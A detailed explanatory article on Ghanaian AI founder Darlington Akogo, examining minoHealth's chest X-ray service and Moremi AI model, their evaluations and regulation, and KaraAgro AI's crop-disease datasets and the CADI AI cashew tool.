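# Darlington Akogo, Ghanaian founder of minoHealth AI Labs and KaraAgro AI

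## Who is Darlington Akogo, and how did he become an AI founder?

Darlington Ahiale Akogo is a Ghanaian artificial intelligence (AI) developer who founded and runs two companies. minoHealth AI Labs, in Accra, builds software that reads medical images such as chest X-rays. KaraAgro AI builds software that detects crop disease from photographs and drone images. He also heads two smaller ventures: the Runmila AI Institute, which offers training in AI, and Gudra AI Studio, which explores uses of AI in other fields.

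As recently as 30 November 2026, Boadu (2026), in *Ghana's Innovators*, introduced him by his work in medical AI. The most recent full list of his posts is in DS-I Africa's *Mr Darlington Akogo*, a speaker biography for an August 2025 meeting on health data at the University of Ghana. It describes him as founder and chief executive of all four organisations, chair of a United Nations group on AI for radiology, and an adviser to an alliance of international development agencies. It also lists him as a former chair of an African Union working group.

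Much of that biography appears nearly word for word in ITU's *Darlington AKOGO*, UNCTAD's *Mr. Darlington Akogo* and HBS Africa Business Club's *Darlington Akogo*. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so the four count as one source, probably Akogo himself.

### The shortage of radiologists

Akogo set out to solve Ghana's lack of radiologists, the doctors who specialise in interpreting X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Sarkodie, Ohene-Botwe and colleagues (2023) made the most careful count, in *Density and regional distribution of radiologists in a low-income country*. They checked the December 2022 register of Ghana's Medical and Dental Council against the records of the Ghana Association of Radiologists and found 93 radiologists for a population of about 31 million, or three per million people. The international guidelines they cite recommend 100 to 120 per million, so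 Ghana would need more than 3,000.

Greater Accra had 54 of the 93 radiologists and the Ashanti region had 19, while seven of Ghana's 16 regions had none. In the Western region, one radiologist served more than two million people.

Three of the seven authors had written a clinical evaluation of minoHealth's software with Akogo the year before, as the reference list in Citi Newsroom's *Solving Ghana's and Africa's radiology crisis* (2025) shows. That connection could have little effect on a head count taken from an official register.

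Other estimates are both lower and higher. Sarkodie and colleagues quote an estimate from 2019 data of fewer than two radiologists per million, which would mean roughly 60 people at most. Akogo said there were "about 100" in 2023. Rosemond Osei Koranteng, a radiologist at the Greater Accra Regional Hospital, put the number of practising radiologists at 90 in slides that use the 2024 population.

In a profile of Akogo, the Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that Ghana has 93 radiologists for 32 million people, but it wrongly gives the ratio as one for every 800,000. The correct ratio is about one for every 344,000.

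Training a radiologist in Ghana takes eight or nine years after medical school: two as a house officer, two or three as a medical officer, and four in a radiology residency. Koranteng's slides list 100 residency positions at three institutions. If every position produced a radiologist who stayed in the country, the number of radiologists would roughly double, to only five or six per million people.

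Akogo wants software to fill this gap, and Citi Newsroom describes an example. A boy in Wa, in the Upper West region, had a chest X-ray for suspected tuberculosis. The image was ready at once, but nobody nearby could interpret it, so the file went to Accra and the report took days. Software that reads X-rays could help there, but it would help less where, as Sarkodie and colleagues point out, clinics also lack X-ray machines.

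### From written rules to machine learning

Akogo gave his fullest account of his early years to the journalist Emmanuel Dogbevi in 2023, for Ghana Business News' *Darlington Akogo and MinoHealth transforming healthcare in Ghana with artificial intelligence*. Akogo, then 28, said he had worked with technology for 12 years, which would mean he started at about 16. He said science-fiction films made him believe in what he calls "tech utopia". An unnamed mentor introduced him to programming and advised him to think about how to use technology to solve the problems he saw. Akogo copied the advice into his journal.

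In 2013 Akogo bought some books and began to build what he calls "good old AI". More often called "good old-fashioned AI", it consists of programs that work from rules and symbols people write by hand. A medical program might contain the rule that a patient with fever, a cough and fast breathing probably has pneumonia. The method's main attraction is that anyone can read such a rule and dispute it.

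A long wait at a hospital turned him towards medicine. He told Dogbevi that he fell ill while visiting the family home in Juapong, got up at about 4:30 to reach the hospital in Akosombo by seven, and saw the ear specialist only after noon. Other people jumped the queue, and he lost his temper. He first thought of an appointment system like the one he knew from Italy. As he read and talked to people, he came to think that the queues were a symptom of Ghana's shortage of clinicians, which better scheduling would not fix. So he asked whether a program could do part of a clinician's work, and he chose pneumonia as the first test.

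Akogo began by writing diagnostic rules, but a set of symptoms that suggested pneumonia could also belong to another condition. Each exception needed another rule, which had its own exceptions, and he concluded that the list was in effect infinite. This is an old problem in AI, because experts recognise far more than they can put into words, and a program made of written rules contains only what someone managed to write down.

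In machine learning, the developer instead collects examples, here X-rays that doctors have labelled as showing pneumonia or not, and has a program work out the pattern. The program starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers. It computes an answer for one X-ray, measures how far that answer is from the doctor's label, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of these corrections, and given good enough examples, the formula also gives useful answers for X-rays outside the collection.

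Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, each working on the output of the one before. In a network for images, the first layers typically respond to edges and patches of light and dark, and later layers respond to combinations of these, such as the outline of a rib or a hazy area in a lung. This approach suits pneumonia because the disease often appears on an X-ray as an opacity, a pale area where healthy lung would look dark. Akogo summarized the change by saying, "Instead of writing rules to try and identify that opacity, just collect the data."

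Akogo had changed the evidence as well as the method, since his rules used symptoms and his network used pictures. An opacity can have other causes too, so the ambiguity that defeated the rules remains. The network learns how doctors resolved it in the examples, including their mistakes. The result is a very large set of numbers that nobody can read like a rule, so finding out whether it works means testing it on patients whose diagnosis is known from another source. Akogo says he came to appreciate the need for testing from the regulatory side. He told Dogbevi that a payments company can launch once the regulator is satisfied that the money arrives, but health regulators ask for more because lives are involved.

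### Italy, the return and a hearing from doctors

At some point he lost his computer and all the work on it. In 2015 he left for Italy, where he did what he calls gigs in the tech industry. He founded minoHealth around the time he returned to Ghana.

People who worked in health care would not listen to Akogo, he told Dogbevi, because he and his colleagues had no "credibility" yet. He describes the same lack of interest in an article under his own name, which MyJoyOnline carries as *Accra provides lessons on how to run an AI start-up*. Focus FM (2023) posted the article's opening in September 2023, and the news digest *Accra has Grown into an Important AI Hub for Africa* credits the article to the *Financial Times*. About half a dozen people came to hear him speak at minoHealth's first public AI event in Ghana, in July 2018.

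He got round this by publishing research papers. minoHealth produced its first, on AI in nutrition and dietetics, in early 2018. A little later Xavier-Lewis Palmer, a biomedical engineer, joined the company, and they published on 3D bioprinting, regenerative medicine, cancer research and immunology. One paper from this period, listed in the World Economic Forum's biography *Darlington Ahiale Akogo*, describes ScaffoldNet, a neural network that detects and classifies the polymer scaffolds on which biologists grow tissue. According to the same biography, he presented research at NeurIPS 2018, one of the largest conferences in machine learning. Most of these subjects had little to do with reading chest X-rays in a Ghanaian hospital, but the papers helped him partly just by being published. Akogo says the work with Palmer is what made health officials start to listen.

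*minoHealth*, an early funding application, supports him on this point. In this undated entry to MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme for social ventures, the company reported a team of five and one to two years of work. It was then testing its software with a large provider, Ghana's National Catholic Health Service.

No available source documents any formal education. The biographies from the ITU, UNCTAD, the World Economic Forum and DS-I Africa mention no school, degree or field of study, and he says he learned from a mentor, from books and by building things. Pulse Ghana's *4 Ghanaians that made it to Forbes Africa's 30 Under 30* (2025) gives the only hint of a university. It says he developed his platform in a "Legon dorm", and the University of Ghana is in Legon. This account is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with his own statement that he started the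 company while living in Europe.

### Where the accounts disagree

The account above is based on Akogo's own words where possible, but he and his interviewers have not always told the story the same way. Two more sources are relevant to the dates: Koba's *Darlington Akogo Automates Medical Diagnostics* (2024) and the text messages Akogo sent to a reporter for GhanaWeb's *The story behind why Bill Gates invited this Ghanaian AI developer* (2023).

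| Source | Hospital visit | Start of minoHealth | Where he was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana Business News | Akosombo, during a stay in Juapong; no year | Registered in 2016 | Italy from 2015, back in Ghana in 2016 |
| Stanford Social Innovation Review | Accra, 2012 | Four years after the visit, so 2016 | Not given |
| MyJoyOnline (his own article) | Not given | 2016 | Europe, back in Ghana in 2017 |
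| Koba | Not given | 2017 | Not given |
| GhanaWeb | Not given | At work "since 2016/17" | Not given |

Akogo probably founded the company in 2016. He told Dogbevi that he registered it that year, and in June 2025 he wrote that he had spent nine years building it. Koba gives 2017, which may mark the start of work in Ghana, since Akogo's own article says he came home that year and set about bringing the technology to hospitals. None of these accounts cites a company register entry, which would settle the date.

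Akogo's signed article places him in Europe at the time, and it deserves more weight on this point than a reporter's paraphrase. The two versions differ only slightly if he moved around the turn of the year. Dogbevi's order of events is loose elsewhere too. He describes the research with Palmer before the lost computer and the departure for Italy, whereas Akogo writes that Palmer joined in 2018.

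The accounts of the hospital visit are harder to reconcile. In the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, he spends a whole day in Accra trying to see a specialist and sees people with serious bleeding whom nobody could attend to. In the Akosombo version, he waits half a day and complains about the queue. Akosombo is a town in the Eastern Region, well outside Accra, so the two place names don't refer to the same hospital. He may have combined two visits, or one of the writers may have misplaced the scene. He probably did wait a long time for a specialist, since both versions include that.

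### Runmila and Gudra

The Runmila AI Institute grew out of the poorly attended 2018 talk. To find a larger audience, minoHealth joined with Global Lab Ghana, a community of science students and teachers in Accra. Several young founders from MEST, a pan-African training scheme and seed fund for technology start-ups, came to one of their introductory sessions, and some attendees asked for proper training. Akogo set up Runmila to run short introductory courses in deep learning. Koba dates the institute to 2019.

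There is reasonable evidence that Runmila taught courses in its early years, though it comes from Akogo. He was still discussing this in Unlocking Africa's *AI in African Healthcare*, a podcast episode that Black Podcasting's *AI in African Healthcare* (2025) dates to 15 September 2025. None of these accounts includes figures for students, graduates or courses. His article mentions more than 1,000 young AI engineers, data scientists and enthusiasts, but that is his estimate for all of Ghana, and he credits Runmila only with helping.

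There is even less evidence about Gudra AI Studio. The World Economic Forum describes it in an early biography of Akogo as exploring AI in energy, art, education and linguistics, but later versions list transportation, sanitation and energy. None of these biographies names a project, client or publication, and Koba's profile, which covers the other three organisations, omits Gudra.

### Honours and press attention

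His best-known honour is a place on the 30 Under 30 list of Forbes Africa, the African edition of the American business magazine. Larnyoh (2025), in *Ghanaian CEO Darlington Akogo Recognised in Forbes Africa's 30 Under 30*, reports that the list, announced on 5 June 2025, celebrates young people who are making an impact across the continent. Akogo was 29, and Pulse Ghana gives his category as technology. DS-I Africa's biography and Akogo's own Facebook post shorten the title to "Forbes 30 Under 30", which suggests a different award because Forbes publishes separate lists under that name for other parts of the world.

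Pulse Ghana credits him with two further prizes, a 2024 African Innovate Award and a 2025 Ghana Tech Excellence Award. The DS-I Africa biography lists many of his other distinctions but neither of these.

That biography does list him among the "Global Top 100 Most Influential People of African Descent" in healthcare. An organisation called Most Influential People of African Descent (MIPAD) compiles these lists. The UNCTAD and Harvard biographies also mention the honour, but none of them gives a year.

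The World Economic Forum lists Akogo as a member of the Global Shapers hub in Ho, the capital of Ghana's Volta region. Global Shapers is a network of young people who run local projects.

The Gates Foundation has given him his most prominent exposure abroad. In its video *A scientist uses AI to give Africans control of their health*, he explains how a "digital doctor" could save lives. The foundation also funds minoHealth, so the video is better read as a funder presenting its grantee than as an independent assessment of the software.

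The same connection led to a dinner with Bill Gates in 2023. Akogo told GhanaWeb that the foundation was excited about the company's work and invited him to a private dinner at Gates's home with its president of global health. In a Facebook post of 31 August, which GhanaWeb (2023) reprinted, he said they spent about four hours discussing language models for global health, minoHealth's own model, and the regulation and safety of AI. He wrote that the other guests came from the foundation, Gates Ventures, Microsoft and the White House. Akogo, who is the source for these details, ranked the evening among the top five moments of his life.

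## What has minoHealth AI Labs built, and how well does it work?

minoHealth has two main products. The first is a web service, open since late 2022, that marks signs of disease on chest X-rays. The second is Moremi AI, a language model that takes in medical images and writes reports about them. The company probably released it in the second half of 2024. One published comparison with radiologists supports the X-ray work, and it covers two conditions. For Moremi AI there are only the company's own scores, which are poor on chest X-rays.

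### The chest X-ray service

A clinician uploads a patient's X-ray and fills in a form about the patient. In less than a minute, the software lists the abnormal signs it has found and draws a box around each. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the first ten images are free and each one after that costs $2. The company had earlier told MIT Solve that it would charge each health facility about $300 a month. The newer price is lower for small clinics that send fewer than 150 images a month.

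*Democratizing quality healthcare* (Akogo, 2024), a set of slides about the company, lists all 14 conditions the service looks for. They include cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung), nodules and a catch-all, "other lesion". Most are signs that several diseases can cause. Pneumonia and tuberculosis are not on the list. For the boy in Wa with suspected tuberculosis, the service could have drawn a box around a suspicious patch of lung, but a clinician would still have had to work out what it was.

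The 2016 date that the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* gives for this tool is almost certainly wrong. Awumah (2023), in *Improved Chest Pre-Diagnosis X-Ray launched by MinoHealth*, reported the launch of version 1.4.1 in February 2023. Akogo told Awumah that this version diagnosed 14 conditions and showed where each one was, whereas the November 2022 version had only separated healthy images from diseased ones. Akogo also wrote in a MyJoyOnline article that the platform came out of the company's clinical evaluation, which dates from 2022.

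minoHealth did have earlier software. When it applied to MIT Solve it had networks for nine conditions, including breast cancer and pneumonia. The user chose a condition and the network answered yes or no. The company was still running field tests at that point, so the magazine probably attached the company's founding date to the product.

The magazine also says the tool accurately analyses mammograms, CT scans and MRI scans. Akogo described all three as future additions in February 2023, and a year later his slides added only mammograms of the three. In GhanaWeb's *Ghanaian tech group develops an AI tool to aid in health diagnosis* (2024), he says the tool cannot detect a stroke on a complex brain MRI and that clinicians should make the final decision.

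### The comparison with radiologists

In 2022 minoHealth tested two of its models on 100 chest X-rays, 59 from Ghana, 20 from Vietnam and 21 from the United States. Four radiologists working in Ghana, with five to 20 years' experience, read the same images independently. The models and the radiologists looked for cardiomegaly and pleural effusion.

The main measure was the AUC-ROC, which is the chance that the test gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

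The radiologists' pooled answers scored 0.89 for pleural effusion and 0.94 for cardiomegaly, where they beat one of the two models. In an article, Akogo summed up the study as "AI outperformed the radiologists". That is too broad, because the result for cardiomegaly depends on the model and on whether the radiologists are scored individually or together.

Scoring radiologists individually by AUC-ROC can also be unfair to them. A model gives each image a number, such as 0.83, which ranks the images. A radiologist who answers only yes or no sorts them into two groups, and each pair of a diseased and a healthy image in the same group counts as a tie, worth half a point. The AUC-ROC then equals the average of sensitivity, the share of diseased cases the radiologist catches, and specificity, the share of healthy cases the radiologist clears. A radiologist with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity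 would score 0.85, no matter how well they could have ranked the doubtful cases. Four radiologists together can give an image zero to four votes, which restores some of the ranking. If the study collected yes-or-no answers, part of the models' lead over individual radiologists comes from the scoring method.

The results also depend on who decided which patients had each condition. In his slides, Akogo mentions a "gold standard" but doesn't explain who set it. An ultrasound scan would be a strong check on cardiomegaly because it measures the heart directly. If the standard was other radiologists' reading of the same X-rays, the study measured agreement with those radiologists. A network trained on the same group's labels would then have an advantage over the four radiologists from outside that group.

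The company tested its own product on a small sample, and the results were weaker on the Vietnamese images. There were only 20 of those, so a couple of misread X-rays could explain much of the drop. A network can also be expected to do worse on images from unfamiliar machines or a different mix of patients. The study covered two of the 14 conditions on the current list and came before version 1.4.1, so it is at best indirect evidence about the service clinicians have used since.

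### What a positive result is worth

minoHealth also ran its models on a larger set of 561 Ghanaian X-rays. With 21 positive cases in 561, this set shows something that a sensitivity figure hides.

A hypothetical model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would catch about 19 of the 21 diseased cases and wrongly flag 54 of the 540 healthy ones. Only about 19 of its 73 positive results would be correct, a positive predictive value of about 26%. If half the patients had the disease, that value would be 90%.

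Negative results look much more reliable. The model clears about 488 images, and only two of those patients are ill, so more than 99% of its negative results are correct. This suits the use Akogo described to Awumah, in which images without disease never reach the overburdened specialist, but it also means that nobody may look again at the two cases the model missed.

Twenty-one cases are also too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. A model that caught 19 of them would have an observed sensitivity of 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 97%.

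### Moremi AI

The X-ray service can only choose from its 14 labels. Moremi AI is a multimodal large language model, a model that learns to predict the next word from large amounts of text and can also take in images or sound. It converts an X-ray into numbers that it can process alongside words, then writes a report word by word. The clinician can then ask follow-up questions. Moremi AI can describe things that aren't on any fixed list, but it can also write fluently about something that isn't in the image.

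The Gates Foundation funded the radiology part. According to the official grant page, Grand Challenges' *Foundation Model for Radiology*, Akogo's team planned to further train a multimodal model on medical images and their matching reports from facilities in Ghana and elsewhere in Africa. The team would then evaluate the model's reports with automatic measures and human judges, and run field tests with clinicians. The page doesn't list the grant amount or any results.

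The company published its scores in minoHealth AI Labs' *Moremi AI*, an undated technical report. It cites the paper on Meta's Llama 3 models from July 2024, so it can't be older than that. In August 2024 GhanaWeb described a tool, revamped that year, that could write reports and recommend treatment, which fits. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid cancer | Predict recurrence from 13 clinical features | 97.43% |
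| Breast tumour | Benign or malignant, from laboratory results | 96.2% |
| Malaria | Parasite present or absent in a blood sample | 80.29% |
| Medical knowledge | Multiple-choice questions | 78.99% |
| Tuberculosis | Tuberculosis or normal, from a chest X-ray | 51.28% |
| CheXpert | Classify 2,370 chest X-rays by abnormality | 50.91% |
| VQA-RAD | Answer questions about radiology images | 32.37% |
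| Breast tissue | Invasive cancer or not, from tissue images | 15.9% |

Moremi AI did best on numerical or text data. Its 96.2% score for breast tumours is based on laboratory results and biomarkers, so it doesn't show that the model can interpret mammograms. Several of the strong scores come from well-known public datasets, some decades old. The model's training data may have included those cases and their answers, which would inflate its scores.

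Moremi AI mostly did badly with images, although malaria was an exception. On the tuberculosis test, which has two possible answers, it did about as well as random guessing would if half the X-rays showed the disease. Ordinary image networks can do far better on this kind of task. According to Akogo's slides, his Runmila AI Institute and the data-science platform Zindi ran a contest to separate tuberculosis X-rays from normal ones, and the winning entry scored 99.4%. The gap is large, though the two tests may have used different images and measures.

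The breast-tissue score of 15.9% is also strange because it is far below chance for a two-way question. Reversing every answer would raise it to 84.1%. A score this low suggests a fault in the test, such as swapped labels or answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

minoHealth lists the tasks on which its models scored below 50% as limitations. The tuberculosis test escapes that list by just over one point, even though 50% on a two-way question can mean that the model has learned nothing useful.

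The company nevertheless rates Moremi AI "excellent" at chest X-ray reports, pathology and fundoscopy, which examines the back of the eye. On one eye test, the model sorted images into eight categories and got 11.8% right, slightly worse than guessing at random. minoHealth doesn't explain who awarded the ratings, how many reports they read or what "excellent" means. It prints two of the model's reports beside a radiologist's, one on a chest X-ray and one on a mammogram, and concedes that the model's findings tend to lack detail.

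The tests may understate the quality of the model's reports, because further training on reports could make a model good at writing them but still poor at multiple-choice labels. Two examples are too few to show this, and it would take a blind comparison on a reasonable number of patients.

The company calls Moremi AI "production-ready" in the introduction, but by the end it describes a beta version for education and research support and tells users to verify every response. Physicians can edit each report before finalising it.

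No available source gives newer medical scores for Moremi AI or describes an independent test of it. A later preprint, *Moremi Bio Agent* (August 2025), is about designing antibiotics. Harrison.ai's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology language model whose image-reading part was trained on about six million pairs of images and reports. It was the only system in the company's comparison to reach the pass standard in a simulation of the FRCR, the UK's qualifying exam for radiologists. This was also a developer's test of its own product, but it shows that Moremi AI's 2024 X-ray scores are well short of what this kind of model can now achieve.

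### Funders and users

The *Stanford Social Innovation Review* names the Gates Foundation, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Lacuna Fund as funders. The Grand Challenges page confirms the Gates grant. The magazine doesn't give amounts or separate cash from help such as free computing.

In his slides, Akogo links some of the funding to specific projects. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for machine-learning datasets in regions where they are scarce, supported work with Makerere University on detecting malaria in blood samples. Two British public funders, UKRI and the NIHR, backed an Imperial College London project on handheld tests for infectious diseases, with minoHealth as the AI partner. Neither project's funding paid for the chest X-ray service.

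It is harder to establish who uses the software. In its MIT Solve entry, the company said it expected to serve an average of three million people within 12 months, mostly through the National Catholic Health Service, its testing partner. No results from that trial are available. Akogo later wrote that facilities and clinicians in Ghana had adopted the platform, but did not name any.

The figures for other countries all seem to come from the company. Akogo's article mentions users in more than 20 countries, and his February 2024 slides give 54. CGTN's *Faces of Africa—Darlington Akogo* (2026), a short item from the Chinese state broadcaster, repeated "more than 50 countries" without evidence. It also credited the diagnoses to "Moremi bioagent", apparently confusing the medical model with the company's biology software. PulseAugur's *Ghanaian AI health firm MinoHealth expands to 50+ countries*,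 an automatic summary of a social-media post, describes the users as hospitals.

The figure of "users in 54 countries" could be accurate without showing wide use, because a single user is enough to add a country. According to Awumah, even patients could register with a Google or LinkedIn account, and the first ten readings were free. The number also appears not to have grown between 2024 and 2026, so it is weak evidence of recent expansion.

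The *Stanford Social Innovation Review* reported that Akogo had signed a partnership in late 2023 with an American organisation that he could not yet name. No available source identifies the organisation or describes patients who have benefited.

### Approval and supervision

GhanaWeb reported in 2024 that Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority had certified the tool. Akogo's slides from February 2024 also describe the radiology system as certified. Neither source gives a certificate number or date, or identifies which version the regulator examined. The version matters because a certificate for software that draws boxes around 14 signs might not cover a language model that writes reports and recommends treatment.

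Ghanamma's *AI in Ghanaian Hospitals* (2026), a republished article from October, argues that such software sits in a regulatory "grey zone" and that nobody can easily point to a Ghanaian body that has approved these tools' performance for the local population. Both accounts could be right, since a regulator can register a product without measuring its accuracy on Ghanaian patients. A register entry from the authority would help settle the question.

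The Ghana Association of Radiologists has warned that Ghana will not legally recognise reports that AI systems issue independently, Adams (2026) reported in May in *AI radiology reports without oversight are illegal*. It told facilities that use AI in this way to stop at once. The association has a professional interest in who may report on scans, but the risk of missing a cancer is also a good reason to want a responsible doctor.

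minoHealth's stated practice fits the warning, since clinicians check the reports and can change them. The difficulty is in the places where the software would help most. The association wants "appropriately trained and duly licensed medical practitioners" to interpret images, and seven of Ghana's regions had no radiologist at the last careful count. If a general doctor's signature is enough, Moremi AI could work there. If it takes a radiologist's, the software can save time on each report, but the file still has to go to Accra or Kumasi.

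### Whose patients trained the software?

The October article is mainly about training data. It cites Emmanuel Raphael Samani, who argues that a system trained on patients from Boston or Berlin may fail on a patient from Bolgatanga, in northern Ghana. The doctor sees no on-screen warning that the software wasn't trained on patients like this one. The article names minoHealth among the Ghanaian companies trying to build models on local data.

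Some evidence supports that description. The company told MIT Solve that it trained its early systems on open datasets, closed datasets and data that it and its collaborators had gathered. The Gates grant was for training on African images. But neither source shows how much of the finished software's training data came from Ghana.

Testing on local patients matters at least as much as training on local data, because the origin of the training data doesn't determine whether a model works in Ghana. minoHealth's best evidence from local testing is the 2022 study, with its 59 Ghanaian images and the further set of 561. The company doesn't identify any of the datasets behind Moremi AI's published medical scores as Ghanaian.

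The government has begun to ask for such evidence. In August 2026, Grace Ayensu-Danquah, the deputy health minister, said that medical AI must be clinically validated, secure and affordable, according to Larbie's *Ghana, China push AI innovation in healthcare* (2026). Ghanamma's *Is Ghana ready for an Artificial Intelligence-driven healthcare system* (2026) adds that Ghana launched a national AI strategy in April, along with plans for a $250 million computing centre, and ratified revised guidelines on health data and medical records in November.

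## What does KaraAgro AI do for farmers?

KaraAgro AI's software checks crops for disease, pests and stress. The company has also published large sets of labelled crop images and a free program for checking cashew trees. Ghana's agriculture ministry reportedly uses the company's tools, but no available source measures their effect on harvests or incomes.

Akogo founded KaraAgro AI for much the same reason as minoHealth. In TechCabal's 2025 article *Farming takes flight*, he explains that farming needs agronomists, soil scientists and plant pathologists, and that Africa can't train them fast enough. "The bottleneck is skilled labour," he said. His answer is software that contains some of these experts' knowledge and costs little to use.

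KaraAgro existed by February 2021 at the latest, although Ghana News Agency's *karaAgro AI and partners secure funding for machine learning project* gives no founding year. The article is dated 25 February, without a year, but the grant Akogo announced in it was for crop images that his team was already collecting in September 2021. The company had an Android app by then.

### From phone photographs to drones

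With the app, a farmer photographed a plant and the software checked the photo for disease. The farmer still had to walk to each sick plant and notice that something was wrong, so KaraAgro moved to drones. According to TechCabal, KaraAgro's software now checks drone images for disease, water stress, ripeness and areas that need fertiliser.

Drones have another advantage with tree crops. On a cashew plantation, Akogo told the German broadcaster DW that a person walking through the farm can't see the tops of the trees, so a disease that starts there can spread unnoticed (Kaledzi and Schneider, 2024, *How Ghana is using AI to improve food security*, transcript on Dailymotion).

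The change was probably more gradual than it sounds. KaraAgro AI's *Agriculture 2.0 for all*, a set of slides from around the time of the grant, lists a drone platform beside the phone app. The company had already mapped disease in a cocoa field for the Cocoa Research Institute of Ghana and spent four months measuring 1,000 varieties of groundnut for SARI, an agricultural research institute in northern Ghana.

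KaraAgro AI still works in plant breeding. Breeders grow thousands of varieties in small plots and have to measure them all to find the best. Akogo told TechCabal that his company's drones had taken these measurements for cowpea, soybeans and maize. A crop scientist at the University of Ghana told France 24 (2023) that a new variety takes eight to ten years to develop and that AI shortens the work, though she didn't say by how much. Farmers would benefit only once they could buy the better seed.

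### The Lacuna Fund dataset

The grant came from the Lacuna Fund, which also supported minoHealth's malaria work. KaraAgro shared it with Makerere University in Uganda, the Nelson Mandela African Institution of Science and Technology in Tanzania and the Namibia University of Science and Technology. Ghana News Agency reported that the fund paid up to $500,000 per project, but the amount of this grant isn't in any available source.

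According to the company's slides, the target was 140,000 images covering seven crops and about 20 diseases and pests. Ghana's share was 30,000 images of maize and cocoa, and its team had 40 people.

The partners delivered most of this. Lacuna Fund's *Agriculture Domain* lists 127,046 images of cassava, maize, beans, bananas and cocoa, which is 91% of the target. Pearl millet, which was in the grant announcement, is missing. The dataset also has 39,300 spectral measurements, which record how much light a plant reflects at different wavelengths and may reveal a disease before people can see it.

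Ghana came closer to its target. Dataset Ninja, a site that catalogues image collections, lists 16,552 maize images and 11,978 cocoa images, a total of 28,530, or 95% of the plan. The archive records for *The KaraAgro AI Maize Dataset* (Akogo, Samori and colleagues) and *The KaraAgroAI Cocoa Dataset* (Akogo, Acquaye and colleagues) together list just under 40 people, so the planned team size also looks right.

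For the cocoa set, collectors used a KaraAgro Android app to photograph farms in all seven cocoa-growing regions from September to December 2021. The images show healthy plants, anthracnose (a fungal disease) and swollen shoot virus, which can kill a tree within two or three years. The maize set covers healthy plants, maize streak virus and the fall armyworm, a caterpillar that eats the crop.

The maize images are less useful for catching armyworm early. Dataset Ninja lists 5,138 images with damage from the caterpillars but only 301 with armyworm eggs, so a network trained on them would have far more examples of attacks that have already begun.

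Anyone can use the maize images for free. AIMS's *KaraAgro AI Maize*, a page of student project ideas, warns that differences in camera quality between regions can mislead a network. If most of the sick plants came from regions with poorer cameras, for example, the network could learn to recognise blurry pictures instead of disease.

KaraAgro and Makerere published a second Lacuna-funded dataset, with 14,870 drone images of cashew, cocoa and coffee trees in Ghana and Uganda. Its labels mark fruit as unripe, ripe or spoiled. Software trained on this data could count the fruit and estimate a harvest, which would help farmers plan labour and sales.

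### The cashew project

KaraAgro's best-documented product is CADI AI, short for Cashew Disease Identification with Artificial Intelligence. GIZ, the German government's development agency, paid for it through two programmes, one on open AI and one on farm products in West Africa.

The project began with interviews. *Precision agriculture solutions; Artificial Intelligence to rescue of cashew farmers in Ghana* (Duhoe, 2022) describes one meeting with officials, researchers, larger farmers and processors, and another at Offuman with an association of small-scale farmers, most of them women. Both groups named pests and disease as a main concern. The small-scale farmers singled out two insects, helopeltis and anoplocnemis, and KaraAgro planned software to detect both.

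*Localized Data Work as a Precondition for Data-Centric ML* (Akogo, Samori and colleagues, 2023), a paper for a machine-learning conference workshop, describes how the team next flew a manually controlled drone over cashew farms in the Bono region for six days, split between November 2022 and January 2023. The drone stayed two to ten metres up, close enough to show damage on leaves and fruit. Its battery limited how much ground it could cover, and its rotors sometimes stirred up leaves and spoiled the images. After removing blurred images and any with people in them, the team had 4,736 images.

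KaraAgro's data scientists then drew a box around every visible problem and labelled it as insect, disease or abiotic stress (damage from non-living causes such as drought or poor soil). Stephen Torkpo, an agricultural scientist at the University of Ghana, recommended the labels, trained the staff and settled doubtful cases.

These labels are much broader than the ones originally planned. The team chose them partly because it wanted a general early-warning system and partly because it had limited resources for collecting and labelling images. As a result, CADI AI can report insect damage but can't identify whether helopeltis caused it.

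The team trained YOLO v5X, an existing object detector, on 3,788 of the images. An object detector draws boxes around objects in an image and labels them, as minoHealth's X-ray service does. The team used another 710 images to check progress during training and 238 for testing.

The last step was a desktop program. The user loads drone images, and the program marks the problems it finds and shows on a satellite map where each picture was taken. The images must have GPS coordinates. Once installed, the program works mostly offline, which matters on farms with poor internet connections.

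### How accurate is CADI AI?

The best version had a mean average precision of 0.648, on a scale from 0 to 1. This doesn't mean that the program is right 64.8% of the time. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps enough with the box a person drew, usually by at least half of their combined area. The evaluator goes through the model's boxes from the most to the least confident and tracks two things: the share of boxes that are correct, called precision, and the share of real problems found so far, called recall. Average precision summarises the first across all levels of the second. The evaluator calculates it separately for each label and then takes the mean:

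mean average precision = (insect + disease + abiotic) / 3 = 0.648

This formula weights each label equally, although some labels are much more common than others. KaraAgro AI's *Cashew Disease Identication with Artificial Intelligence (CADI-AI) Dataset* contains 13,960 boxes for abiotic stress, 7,032 for disease and 1,618 for insects. According to Akogo and colleagues, the model does well on insects but has trouble telling disease from abiotic stress. If it scored 0.80 on insects, the other two labels, which make up 93% of the boxes, would average 0.57.

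Confusing those two could cost a farmer money, because a fungicide won't help a tree that lacks water or nutrients.

The score could also be too high. It is the best of 27 listed training runs, and the next best reached 0.616. If the team chose the best run using the same images that produced its score, some of its lead is luck. In most runs the network overfitted, learning details of the training images that didn't help with new ones. This often happens when a dataset is small for the size of the network.

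The test may also have left out healthy trees, because the labelling rules required staff to discard any image in which they found nothing wrong. The team did add some background images to the training data for the best model, but if the test images followed the rule, the score is weak evidence of how often CADI AI would raise a false alarm on a healthy tree.

The team says the dataset is not representative. It covers one region over six days, in a year when cashew trees bloomed unusually late. A fair test would use farms in other regions and a different season, with an agronomist checking the trees on the ground.

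On the page for its *CADI AI* program, KaraAgro AI describes the program as a demo, gives no treatment advice and tells users to check the results with an agronomist or extension officer before acting. This caution is sensible, but it means farmers still need skilled people, who are in short supply. The program can help an expert decide which trees to visit first, but a farmer without access to an expert gets much less from it.

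### Does local data have to come first?

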